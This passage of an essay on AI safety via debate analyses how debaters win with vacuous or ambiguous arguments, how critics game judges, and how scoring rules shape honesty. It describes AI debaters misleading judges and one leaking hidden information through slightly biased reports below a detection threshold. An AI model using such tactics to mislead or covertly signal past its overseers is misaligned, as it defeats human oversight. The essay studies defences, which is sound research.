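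In the dead server example, a judge who looks for a lie won't find one, because the log is genuine and both debaters agree that the suite fails. The judge can still rule that the proponent has been misleading, but only after noticing that the log is irrelevant to what the overseer wants to know.

The instructions also tell the judge that if the debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume there are no other obvious objections worth accepting. A vacuous step that the opponent has overlooked may therefore seem sounder to the judge than to someone who read the argument without these instructions. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this assumption was not the right one, but had not found a better one. Barnes also told the podcast host Filan in an interview that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the other debater has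 raised all the relevant criticisms.

In his replies to abramdemski, Christiano says that when no rounds are left, a judge shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. He also expects judges to disregard a statement if a debater could defend a conflicting one equally well in the time available.

By following that second piece of advice, the judge would catch the dead server case, because the log supports the opposite conditional just as well. The judge would still miss the spelling correction case, because nobody can defend the claim that a harmless patch is unsafe. To catch it, the judge would have to vary the antecedent and ask whether the argument works equally well for "if the suite fails, the patch is safe".

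### Claims that change their meaning

In the physics debates, the dishonest debater often exploited an ambiguous claim. Barnes and colleagues describe a two-step argument, "X is true" and "X implies Y", in which X has two meanings.

| Meaning of X | Is X true? | Does X imply Y? | Step the opponent should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker meaning | yes | no | "X implies Y" |
| Stronger meaning | no | yes | "X is true" |

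Neither meaning makes both steps sound, but the proponent adopts the weaker meaning when the opponent attacks "X is true" and the stronger one when the opponent attacks "X implies Y".

In one of their examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support this, the debater says there are two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the supporting claim is true, but adding those two to the three primes up to 5 counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the supporting claim is false because 7 is the only prime in the range.

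The problem first came up in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow, because the air no longer takes up room below the surface. If "the iceberg" includes the air, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but it doesn't displace more. The honest debater could try to explain the switch between meanings, but this didn't work reliably within a few hundred characters. A harder concept might have more possible meanings than the debaters had room to discuss.

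### Cross-examination

The team's solution was to let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which knows only what the opponent knew just after writing the claim. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters. The debater can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answers to show the judge. As Barnes explained to Filan, the copy doesn't know which step is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two that conflict.

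In theory, cross-examination also expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is ideal. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Because people can't be copied, the researchers suggested that debates between people instead bring in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

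The antecedent of a conditional can shift in the same way. Suppose a test suite skipped its security tests, and the proponent argues that the patch is safe because the suite passes and, if the suite passes, the patch is safe. When the opponent attacks the first step, the proponent says "passes" means that no test that ran has failed. When the opponent attacks the second, the proponent says it means that every test ran and succeeded. The opponent can ask a copy of the proponent from the start of the debate whether a suite with skipped tests counts as passing. If the answer is yes, the opponent attacks the second step. If it is no, the opponent attacks the first.

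Cross-examination works by exposing contradictions, but a vacuous conditional may not contain one. In the dead server example, "the suite passes" means that every test succeeds, and the opponent would get that same answer from any number of copies. Under that meaning the antecedent is false, so the material conditional is true and the proponent has no contradiction to hide.

The meaning of "if" can also shift, and cross-examination helps a little with this. The opponent could ask, "If someone deleted the failing test and the suite then passed, would you still say the patch was safe?" A proponent that answers yes has claimed more than the log can support. If it answers no, it has admitted that the claim is no use as a rule, and the opponent can quote that admission when objecting that the claim is irrelevant. However, a proponent that means only the material conditional can answer no without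 contradicting itself, so the judge must still decide whether a claim with that meaning is worth accepting.

### Debating which answer is better

The OpenAI team later added the rule described above, which lets debaters respond to a misleading argument by debating which answer is better. This made the objection to structure part of every round, so the honest debater no longer had to find a false claim to attack.

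The team also stopped asking whether claims were true and instead had the debaters give competing answers to questions. One reason was that the truth of a claim can be unclear, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. A conditional with a false antecedent raises a similar difficulty, since philosophers disagree about whether it is true, false or neither. A judge who only compares two answers doesn't have to settle that disagreement.

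Suppose the question is whether to accept patches that pass the suite. One debater answers, "Yes, because if the suite passes, the patch is safe," and cites the log. The other answers, "Not yet, because nothing can pass at the moment and the tests don't check for security holes." The second answer is better on any theory of conditionals. But comparing answers helps the judge only if one debater offers a better one. If both rely on the log, one to argue "safe" and the other "unsafe", the judge has to choose between two useless answers.

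### What competitive policy debate offers

Student debaters and their judges have long dealt with disputes about relevance. In American policy debate, an affirmative team proposes a plan that falls under a set topic, called the resolution, and a negative team opposes it. *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013), a textbook for school debaters, lists five ways to answer an argument: challenge its relevance, deny the claim, attack the reasons for it, attack the evidence, or turn the argument to one's own advantage.

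The negative team can also make a topicality challenge, which argues that the plan falls outside the resolution. The challenge has four steps: define a term in the resolution, show that the plan doesn't fit the definition, say why the definition is a good one, and explain why the point should decide the debate. An opponent in AI debate could use the same steps against a vacuous argument. It could define support as a reason to expect q when p is true, and show that the log contains no such reason. It could then argue that an overseer who will rely on the verdict needs such support, and that the proponent should lose without it. The proponent could reply with its own definition, as affirmative teams often do, and the judge would have to choose between the two definitions.

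The affirmative team has the burden of proving that there is a serious problem, that the present system can't solve it and that the plan can. If it fails to prove any one of these, or the judge can't decide, the usual rule is that the negative team wins, because judges presume in favour of leaving things as they are. If the proponent of "if p then q" had a similar burden to show a link, it would lose with the log as its only evidence, even if the opponent only pointed out that no link had been shown.

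Policy debaters also have names for objections that match the two kinds of vacuous win. A team that says a plan will cause some harm must show that the harm wouldn't happen without the plan (uniqueness) and that the plan would cause it (the link). The other team can answer "non-unique" or "no link". The spelling correction is non-unique, since the patch is safe whatever the tests show, and the dead server example has no link. A team also can't win by showing that Congress would never pass the plan, because under a convention called fiat, both sides assume that the plan goes ahead and argue about whether it should. A similar convention for conditionals would stop the proponent from relying on p being false, and unlike the third view, it would not void the debate.

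Debaters can use these labels without making a serious argument about relevance. Smelko and Smelko also supply stock answers, including "no link" and "non-unique", for debaters who know nothing about the argument they are answering. They say that these answers may not win but that sounding confident will at least earn speaker points. An AI system trained against a judge might also learn to give stock answers confidently.

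### The May 2026 proposal

A forum post from May 2026, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, recommends that researchers borrow from policy debate. It responds to recent experiments in which one AI system proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. The critic learned to save its best criticism for the last turn, when nobody could reply. Policy debaters may not introduce new arguments in their closing speeches, called rebuttals. The affirmative team speaks last but also has the burden of proof. The post also recommends cross-examination, partly because it lets debaters argue about what standards the judge should apply.

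A ban on late arguments would help in disputes about vacuity. The opponent would have to object to the missing link while the proponent still had time to supply it. A proponent that had relied on the log throughout couldn't switch to test coverage in its last speech.

Two former competitive debaters who have run experiments on AI debate were sceptical. David Africa, who won and later judged at a major international tournament, replied that human debate teaches more about how AI debate could fail than about how to make it work. Debaters learn to talk very fast and to misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and Africa had seen something similar with AI systems. Ethan Elasky wrote that in the most competitive formats the debaters often don't discuss the resolution at all. Elasky added that human teams present their whole case at the start, whereas AI debate is supposed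 to handle arguments too large to write out. Even so, Elasky suggested training the judge in free-text debates to enforce a related rule, that a debater must make each argument in its first speech or in direct response to something new.

Their criticism matters for vacuous wins because the judges in those formats already have the power to rule on relevance. If Elasky is right, that power did not keep the debaters on the topic, and competition rewarded skill at persuading judges that something else was more important.

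### The burden on the judge

The main objection to this view is that it leaves the whole problem to the judge. In the physics debates, the judge was there because they did not understand the subject. Whether the escape of the air matters to the water level is a question about physics, so a judge who can't evaluate the claims may be no better at evaluating their relevance. Telling the judge to look for lies doesn't avoid this. As abramdemski observed, a judge who catches a debater in a false statement may not know what to conclude, because the mistake may have nothing to do with the answer. A reader of Barnes and colleagues predicted that a debater trapped on one point would start arguing that the point was irrelevant.

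A dishonest opponent can also falsely object that a good argument is irrelevant. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* uses the term "pseudo-defeater" for an objection that initially convinces the judge even though the argument is sound. "Your evidence doesn't bear on the question" would often be an effective one, since it sounds reasonable and raising it requires no knowledge of the subject.

In the interview with Filan, Barnes accepted that AI systems might learn to make arguments that people wrongly find convincing, but argued that good rules leave the judge with a much smaller task. The debaters know where the real disagreement is and can lead the judge to it, so the judge rules on one narrow question after seeing each side's best case. Researchers can study the game mathematically until the only open question is whether a person who sees those few sentences of argument will decide correctly.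 They could also let debaters challenge a dubious persuasive tactic, appoint monitors to watch for suspicious arguments, or ban some kinds of rhetoric. Barnes was still not confident that these measures would be enough, but thought that if people can't favour the truth even slightly when the debaters are evenly matched, the prospects for oversight are poor in any case.

This reply is stronger for disputes about facts than for disputes about relevance. A judge can check whether a test contacts a dead server without knowing why anyone asked. But to decide whether the dead server supports the claim, the judge has to know how the overseer will use the verdict. The judge should focus mostly on the final round, which may not include that information, though the 2019 rules allow the judge to read earlier rounds for context. A designer could also put the intended use into the claim, for example "A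 pass on this suite is a good enough reason to accept a patch." The proponent would then have to explain how a log of failures could show that, and the judge would not need a theory of conditionals to see that it can't.

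## What zero-sum incentives do to each rule

In a zero-sum debate, each debater makes the move most likely to win, whether or not it helps the judge. An opponent who can win by exposing vacuous support has a reason to look for it. But the opponent also gains by calling a good argument irrelevant if the judge is likely to believe the charge. Whether competition discourages vacuous claims therefore depends on how often these attacks succeed against vacuous arguments and how often they succeed against sound ones.

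### An illustrative model

Suppose a proponent can support its answer with either of two conditionals, one vacuous and one whose antecedent is genuinely linked to its consequent. The opponent can make the ordinary attack, which the standard rules allow. It may also be able to make an irrelevance attack, either through one of the four extra attacks or, where the judge decides what counts as support, in ordinary words. It has time for only one attack and picks the one more likely to succeed. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these success rates in AI debate.

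| Claim | Ordinary attack succeeds | Irrelevance attack succeeds | Proponent wins without the irrelevance attack | Proponent wins with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vacuous | 5% | 70% | 95% | 30% |
| genuine | 20% | 35% | 80% | 65% |

The ordinary attack rarely works on the vacuous claim, because that claim is true on the material reading. The genuine claim gives the opponent more to dispute, such as whether a mechanism works as the proponent describes. If the rules let vacuous wins stand, the proponent wins 95 per cent of the time with the vacuous claim and 80 per cent with the genuine one, so training would push the proponent towards vacuous claims. A more skilful opponent wouldn't change this much, since the rules allow no good attack on a vacuous claim. Once the opponent can make the irrelevance attack, the genuine claim is the better choice, with a win rate of 65 per cent compared with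 30 per cent for the vacuous one.

To generalise, let v₁ and v₂ be the success rates of the ordinary attack and the irrelevance attack against the vacuous claim, and let g₁ and g₂ be the rates against the genuine one. The opponent picks the larger rate in each case, so the proponent wins with probability 1 − max(v₁, v₂) or 1 − max(g₁, g₂). It prefers the genuine claim when

max(g₁, g₂) < max(v₁, v₂).

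The best attack on the genuine claim must be less effective than the best attack on the vacuous claim.

A judge can be good at recognising irrelevance and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose a cautious judge upholds the irrelevance attack against 15 per cent of vacuous claims and only 2 per cent of genuine ones. The judge is more than seven times as likely to uphold the attack when it is fair. But the opponent would now use the ordinary attack against the genuine claim, and the proponent would win with that claim 80 per cent of the time. The proponent would still choose the vacuous claim, because it would win with that one 85 per cent of the time.

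Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. Suppose the judge upheld the irrelevance attack against 75 per cent of vacuous claims and 70 per cent of genuine ones. The proponent would prefer to make a genuine claim, because it would win 30 per cent of the time instead of 25, but it would still lose seven out of ten debates in which its argument was sound.

The model also assumes that the opponent has to choose between the attacks. Suppose instead that it can make both, that they succeed independently, and that it needs only one to succeed. The proponent would then win 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 per cent of debates with the vacuous claim and 0.80 × 0.65 = 52 per cent with the genuine one. The genuine claim would still be the better choice, but the condition for this would become (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) > (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂).

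Sometimes the proponent has no genuine claim to make. In the dead server example, it has only the log of failures. Under zero-sum scoring, a 30 per cent chance of winning is better than conceding, so the proponent will try the vacuous claim. The irrelevance attack makes such claims lose more often, but it doesn't stop debaters from making them.

### The irrelevance attack as a weapon

With the numbers in the table, the opponent attacks both claims as irrelevant, because 70 is more than 5 and 35 is more than 20. The judge therefore learns nothing from the accusation alone. The opponent also gives up its ordinary attack on the genuine claim, even if that attack would have exposed a real weakness.

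Barnes and colleagues noticed the same incentive in the 2019 debate format. They pointed out that a dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection that is more than 10 per cent likely to succeed. In the model, an opponent whose ordinary attack has a 20 per cent chance of success gains by charging irrelevance whenever that charge is more likely to succeed, even if it expects the charge to fail two times out of three.

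They added that an honest debater gains by challenging the objection only if that gives it a better chance of winning than conceding. For example, a proponent with a sound argument would concede a false charge of irrelevance if it would win 70 per cent of the time by conceding and arguing on, but only 65 per cent of the time by disputing the charge. Under the 2019 rules, the conceded objection becomes part of the proponent's own argument, so the overseer sees both debaters state that good evidence is irrelevant.

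Kenton and colleagues trained AI systems under similar incentives, with one copy of a model solving mathematics problems and another criticising the solutions. If a fraction r of the judge's votes went to the solver, the critic's reward was 1 − r. A critic that confirmed a correct solution would have helped the overseer but received almost no reward. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all the problems, because the judge favoured long answers. This left the solver little incentive to give right answers rather than wrong ones.

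The critic did help with a word limit. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent when it trained with the judge alone and 77.3 per cent when it trained with an answer key. So a critic can improve training even if the scoring never rewards fairness. But Kenton and colleagues say that the limit can keep a critic from explaining itself clearly. That could be a particular problem when a critic honestly objects that a statement is irrelevant, because explaining why a true statement gives no support takes more words than saying "one of those steps is wrong".

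*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a pattern closer to what the model's condition requires. On programming problems and grid puzzles, adding a critic reduced judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and changed their rejection of right answers by less than 3 points. The critics therefore hurt bad answers more than good ones, although the bad answers were wrong, not vacuously supported. The paper recommends rewarding critics for checkable objections and letting them agree with a good answer, which zero-sum scoring would count as a loss for the critic.

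Debaters can't misuse an extra attack if a calculation decides whether it succeeds. For example, in the protocol by Li and colleagues, the objection that an argument is too sensitive to errors succeeds if and only if the argument's sensitivity exceeds the preset limit. To get the same guarantee for objections of irrelevance, a designer would need an equally definite test of whether p supports q.

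### The dispute over zero-sum scoring

Instead of adding attacks, a designer could change the scoring so that debaters gain nothing from dishonest attacks. Vojtěch Kovařík argued against this in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a 2020 forum post. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which he co-wrote, formally defines debate as a zero-sum game and lets the designer leave some rules to a human judge, such as when to stop because nobody is saying anything relevant.

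Kovařík sees debate as a way to find flaws that people would miss. One AI system proposes an answer, and another is rewarded for exposing its flaws. He considers the seemingly sensible change of penalising both debaters if the debate is inconclusive. Suppose a debater sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but have a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose. More generally, when the total reward can vary, debaters may protect it by not exposing each other's mistakes.

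An honest objection to a vacuous argument is often hard to explain because the proponent has said nothing false. Penalizing debaters for confusing the judge would therefore discourage such objections, which an overseer needs.

Kovařík's argument also applies to the proposal to void a debate when p is false. Suppose a win scores 1, and a loss or a void debate scores 0. Both debaters know that p is false, and the opponent has only a 20 per cent chance of winning the argument about q. The opponent would give up that chance by saying that p is false, so it keeps quiet. The proponent has an 80 per cent chance and keeps quiet for the same reason, so they go on arguing over a supposition that both know is false.

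The incentive changes if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a void debate 0, which makes the game zero-sum. An opponent with a 20 per cent chance of winning now expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 if the debate continues, so it gains by revealing that p is false and voiding the debate. But it also gains by claiming that p is false when p is true. If the judge believed that false claim 35 per cent of the time, the proponent's expected score would fall from 0.6 to 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39.

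Abram Demski reached the opposite conclusion about scoring in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He proposed that the judge assess each contribution as it comes. A debater who seems to defeat the previous argument gains 1 point, and the debater whose argument seems defeated loses 2. Nobody gains or loses points when a debater concedes.

In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other replies that a pet would make it harder to find the next apartment, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first system answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues hardly eat doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first system gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second system then concedes, and each system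 ends with −1.

Demski wanted the scores to add up over the debate so that a debater who kept lying would keep losing points. He also wanted a debater to lose more points for a defeat than it gains for a successful attack. If both were worth 1 point, a debater who replied dishonestly would gain a point and lose it only if the other debater refuted the reply before the debate ended, so it would at worst break even. With a penalty of 2 points, a debater whose lie is refuted loses a point overall, so a beaten debater should prefer to concede.

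This scoring would strongly affect the irrelevance attack. Suppose the judge always finds the attack convincing at first, and the debate ends after the proponent replies. Let the success rates in the table be the chances that the judge still finds the attack convincing after that reply.

| Target of the attack | Chance that the reply refutes it | Opponent's expected score if a defeat costs 1 | Opponent's expected score if a defeat costs 2 |
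|---|---|---|---|
| vacuous claim | 30% | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| genuine claim | 65% | 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 | 1 − 1.30 = **−0.30** |

With a penalty of 1, the opponent attacks both the vacuous claim and the genuine one. With a penalty of 2, it attacks only the vacuous claim, which is what an overseer would want.

The result depends on the judge, however. The opponent attacks only if its objection has a better than even chance of surviving the reply. If proponents learned to defend vacuous claims so well that objections survived only 45 per cent of the time, attacking would have an expected score of 1 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.1, and the opponent would leave the vacuous claim unchallenged. Under ordinary zero-sum scoring, it would have attacked and won 45 per cent of the time.

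In reply to Demski, Rohin Shah suggested that the first debater might make a dishonest argument and the second might concede rather than risk a dishonest answer to its honest objection. Shah thought this was worse than what happens under zero-sum scoring.

Shah also argued that zero-sum scoring already rewards honesty under Demski's assumptions. Demski had assumed that every dishonest argument has a defeater, an explanation of what is wrong with it, so an honest debater can always answer a dishonest one. If chains of replies end before the debate does, the honest debater has the last word and wins. But if every argument, including the honest ones, has a convincing reply, nothing in the game separates honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule based on the judge's decisions can make honesty the only stable way to play.

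Demski conceded that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring, and that its supposed benefit depended on strange assumptions under which debate seemed doomed anyway. He still thought that false replies to honest arguments might be harder to find than true replies to dishonest ones, so training could settle on honesty even if both kinds of reply existed.

Shah's defence of zero-sum scoring doesn't automatically cover vacuous claims. It requires every bad argument to have a defeater that the debate allows. Under the standard dialogue rules, the honest opponent has no permitted attack that defeats a conditional that is true on the material reading. The defence covers such conditionals only if the judge will accept "true, but irrelevant" as a defeater. But a dishonest opponent can then use the same reply against sound arguments, and the outcome again depends on the success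 rates in the model.

### Arguments that leave the opponent untouched

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of debate that handles the material conditional explicitly. Each debater's view is a position, which assigns true or false to every proposition under discussion, so three propositions give eight positions. Debaters take turns introducing arguments, and each argument removes some of the positions. A debater whose position is removed moves to a remaining one that changes as few of the debater's beliefs as possible.

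The argument "p, therefore q" rules out only positions in which p is true and q is false. A debater who denies p can keep its position whether or not it accepts q.

In the basic model, debaters may use any argument that does not rule out the true position. Let p be "the suite passes" and q be "the patch is safe", and suppose both are false, as in the dead server example. Then "p, therefore q" and "p, therefore not q" are both allowed.

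| Position | After "p, therefore q" | After "p, therefore not q" as well |
|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | remains | removed |
| p true, q false | removed | removed |
| p false, q true | remains | remains |
| p false, q false | remains | remains |

Together, the two arguments show that the suite doesn't pass, but they don't rule out either remaining view about the patch. An opponent who knew from the start that the server was dead would not have had to change its mind about anything.

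Each debater in this model wants true beliefs but dislikes changing its mind, and the debaters don't compete for a judge's verdict. A debater's payoff is w × v − d, where v is the number of true beliefs it ends with, d is the number of times it changed a belief, and w is how much it values truth. The game is not zero-sum because both debaters can gain from learning the truth.

Handfield and colleagues compare 16 ways of choosing premises and conclusions, plus refusing to debate. In two of them, which they call "refusenik" strategies, a debater argues from a premise that one side rejects to a conclusion that the other already accepts, so neither has to change their mind. For example, suppose the proponent denies that the suite passes and the opponent already thinks the patch is safe. The proponent could then argue that a pass would show the patch to be safe. In a "bold" strategy, a debater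 argues from a premise that one side believes to a conclusion that the same side rejects. Debaters learn much less when both use refusenik strategies than when at least one uses a bold strategy.

If debaters care little about truth, the stable outcome is usually that both refuse to debate, and on average half of their beliefs are true. Debaters also withdraw more often when they frequently accept bad arguments. Caring more about truth doesn't always help, because in some cases each debater responds by more often choosing arguments that are less useful to the other.

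The model therefore covers true but vacuous claims, and shows exactly how little they affect someone who denies p. But it can't distinguish them from genuine ones, because it treats all propositions as logically independent and an argument can only remove positions. It is also a weak guide to whether AI debaters would choose such claims, because a debater who refuses to argue before a judge normally loses, and an argument that doesn't move the opponent may still convince the judge.

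### Honest debaters with another aim

Even if the rules ensure a correct verdict, a debater may have many ways to support it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could win with accurate evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge, who has not asked about maintenance, might not notice the suggestion.

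They study this in a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024. One debater claims that a long computation, which may include random steps and questions to people, will probably answer yes. At each step, this debater reports the probability that the next bit of the record is 1, and the protocol uses that probability to draw the bit. The other debater can stop the debate and dispute a report. The judge then samples the disputed step and rejects the report if it is off by at least 1/(4d). Here d is at least 150, and larger when small errors matter more to the computation.

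This tolerance leaves the first debater some freedom. For example, it can reveal whether a hidden hypothesis is true by adding a small amount, Δ, to every report if the hypothesis is true and subtracting Δ if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation answers yes. Over T steps, the information it reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until little uncertainty about the hypothesis remains. When d is 150, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, so revealing most of this information could take millions of steps. A larger Δ would take fewer steps but make the debater more likely to lose.

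Their remedy is an extra attack that lets the other debater complain that recent reports have drifted in one direction, even if none is bad enough to dispute alone. The judge compares the average error over the last W steps with a limit that shrinks as W grows. A window of 256 steps is enough to detect a bias of 1/(16d). When the claim is true, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one with a detectable bias wins less than 1 per cent. The attack adds work for the judge but doesn't change the debaters' work at each step.

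The drift attack makes a debater with a correct answer lose because of how the debater supported it. An attack on vacuous support would have to do the same. In the model above, the judge can check reports by sampling, so the drift attack succeeds often against biased reports and seldom against unbiased ones. The proofs don't extend to conditionals, and a vacuous argument would pass the sampling check. A proponent who cites the dead server log can report every failure accurately, so its reports wouldn't drift.

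### When the judge counts evidence

Some theories of debate assume that the truth is easier to support. For example, *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to raise or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must supply four historical examples. One side has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more.

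The politician can rank every possible set of four at random, announce the ranking, and favour whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. The ranking has nothing to do with wages, but it works because the economist with more evidence can form more sets and is therefore more likely to have one near the top. One economist can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the side with less evidence wins about once in 500 debates. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the error becomes small whenever the side that should win has many more arguments available. They also prove that it is computationally hard to determine whether a perfect rule exists.

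Their theorem relies on the politician first checking that each example supports the side that submitted it, so it assumes that the problem of relevance has already been solved. Vacuous claims would undermine that check. The dead server log, for instance, supports opposite conditionals equally well. If the judge accepted such support, neither side would have an advantage in numbers, and the rule would do no better than chance.

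In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) considers debaters that know the correct answer to a question the human can't answer. They state their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human must accept the answer. Otherwise, they present evidence for several rounds. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer or 1 + λ to the score of the true one, and the human picks the answer that then seems most likely. The human selects one of the debaters that gave this answer, and that debater earns 1. Each debater also has a slight preference, ε, for the human to be right or wrong.

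Sornwanee proves two theorems for questions with two possible answers, when λ and ε are small and the debate is long enough. If the truth is slightly easier to support but the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong, all the agents tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, they all tell the truth when their number is odd and lie when it is even.

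The reason is clearest when the truth is easier to support. With two agents, a liar who speaks first will lose, because the other agent can give the true answer, win the debate and keep the whole reward. The first agent therefore tells the truth, and the second gives the same answer, since half the reward is better than none. With three agents, the side with two supplies twice as much evidence, which outweighs the truth's small advantage. Each agent's main incentive is then to be in the majority, and their slight preference for human error leads them all to give the false answer, which the human accepts without hearing a debate.

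These theorems don't cover vacuous claims, because evidence in the model is only a number added to a score. But the model suggests what could happen if a judge gave vacuous evidence for a false answer as much weight as real evidence for the true one. λ would then be zero, which the theorems exclude. With two agents, evidence for opposite answers would cancel out, and the answer the judge had thought more likely beforehand would win. Both agents would therefore give that answer, whether or not it was true.

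## Whether judges notice when support is vacuous

If debate relies on judges to catch vacuous wins, they must react differently to vacuous support than to a real link. No published experiment on AI debate has tested whether they do. Psychologists have come closest, by asking people to evaluate conditionals with false or unrelated antecedents, and researchers have since given some of the same material to language models. Experiments from 2026 show how AI judges behave when debaters are optimised to win their approval, though on tasks where vacuity hardly matters.

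### Conditionals with false antecedents

In a truth-table task, people read a conditional, often about letters and numbers, and then judge whether a case such as "not A and not 2" makes it true, makes it false or is irrelevant to it. On the material reading, every case with a false antecedent makes the conditional true.

*Issues in Reasoning about Iffy Propositions* (Schroyens, 2007) pooled the results for adults. In 21 of the tasks, the cases contained the word "not", and in 11 others they named a different item instead, such as another letter.

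| Case | Wording | "True" | "False" | "Irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p false, q true | "not" | 16% | 57% | 27% |
| p false, q true | different item | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| p false, q false | "not" | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| p false, q false | different item | 10% | 16% | 74% |

"Irrelevant" was the majority answer in only one of the four rows, and Schroyens used this to criticise researchers who had said that most people answer that way. Markovits (2019) still calls it one of the most frequent response patterns, which is compatible with Schroyens's figures.

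The "true" column is the important one for AI debate, because people who gave that answer would presumably let the vacuous win stand. They are a small minority except in the third row, where both parts are false and the case contains "not". Both parts are also false in the dead server example, since the suite doesn't pass and the patch isn't safe. A proponent could also choose the wording. Judges might accept "the suite does not pass and the patch is not safe" as support more readily than "the suite fails and the patch has a security hole". This is only a guess, because the participants judged letters and numbers and nobody was trying to persuade them.

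Judges in a debate usually have to name a winner and can't answer "irrelevant". Schroyens also looked at tasks with only two answers, in which people assumed that the conditional was true and said whether each case was possible. When the wording used "not", 88 per cent accepted the case in which both parts were false, compared with the 49 per cent who called it "true" in the task that allowed "irrelevant". The 39-point difference almost exactly matches the share who answered "irrelevant" in that task. The two tasks ask different questions, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that a judge with only two verdicts may side with the proponent when they would have preferred to answer "irrelevant".

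### Conditionals whose parts are unrelated

In the spelling correction example, the antecedent may well be true but is irrelevant to the consequent. Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2016), in *The relevance effect and conditionals*, tested how people react to conditionals like this. Skovgaard Olsen's (2017) dissertation, *Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test*, reprints the study along with several later experiments.

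Most earlier studies found that relevance made little or no difference. But one used only antecedents that made the consequent more likely, and another used an artificial deck of cards. The 2016 experiment used everyday scenarios. In one, Sophia wants to give her 13-year-old son Tim a Christmas present. Tim loves live role-playing, and Sophia can sew orc costumes. The consequent is that Tim will be excited about the present. An antecedent about part of an orc costume makes this more likely, one about a Barbie doll makes it less likely, and one about whether Sophia regularly wears shoes makes no difference.

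Of the 577 people who took part online, 348 met the criteria for inclusion, and 183 of these rated conditionals with "if". They estimated how probable the consequent was, supposing the antecedent was true, and then rated the whole conditional from 0 to 100 per cent. About half rated its probability and the others its acceptability, meaning whether it would be reasonable to say. The two groups gave very similar ratings. The table shows the average rating predicted for each level of P(q\|p), the participant's own estimate of the conditional probability.

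| Effect of p on q | Rating when P(q\|p) is 50% | Rating when P(q\|p) is 100% | Rise in rating per point of P(q\|p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes q more likely | 58.1 | 97.3 | 0.78 |
| makes q less likely | 33.3 | 63.4 | 0.60 |
| none | 25.3 | **46.3** | 0.42 |

People who were certain that the consequent would be true if the antecedent was rated the conditional at about 97 when the two were related, but only about 46 when they were not. If judges behaved the same way, they would mark down "if the suite passes, the patch is safe" once they saw that the tests had nothing to do with the patch's safety. But a rating of 46 isn't a clear rejection, and participants differed most over the unrelated conditionals. Some rated them by conditional probability alone, while for others that probability made almost no difference, so the verdict in a debate might depend on which kind of judge heard it.

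Another 165 participants rated sentences of the form "even if p, still q". Their ratings rose by about 0.78 per point whether or not the parts were related. This suggests that a proponent who can prove the consequent without the antecedent could honestly say "The patch is safe whether or not the suite passes". With this wording, the proponent claims no link between the tests and the patch's safety, and an overseer is less likely to mistake the sentence for a rule about the tests.

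A later experiment in the dissertation added relevance to the truth-table task. Relevance strongly affected how probable and how acceptable people found a conditional, but had hardly any effect on whether they called it true. A debate judge may therefore be more likely to notice a missing link when asked whether a claim is reasonable than when asked whether it is true. The test in the 2019 rules from Barnes and colleagues, whether an objection makes a claim "more accurate and helpful", is closer to the question of whether the claim is reasonable.

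### Whether the link comes from "if"

Researchers disagree about why people dislike conditionals such as "If Napoleon is dead, Oxford is in England". Some think "if" itself conveys that the consequent follows from the antecedent in some way. Others think people expect any two statements that a speaker puts together to be connected, whether or not "if" joins them.

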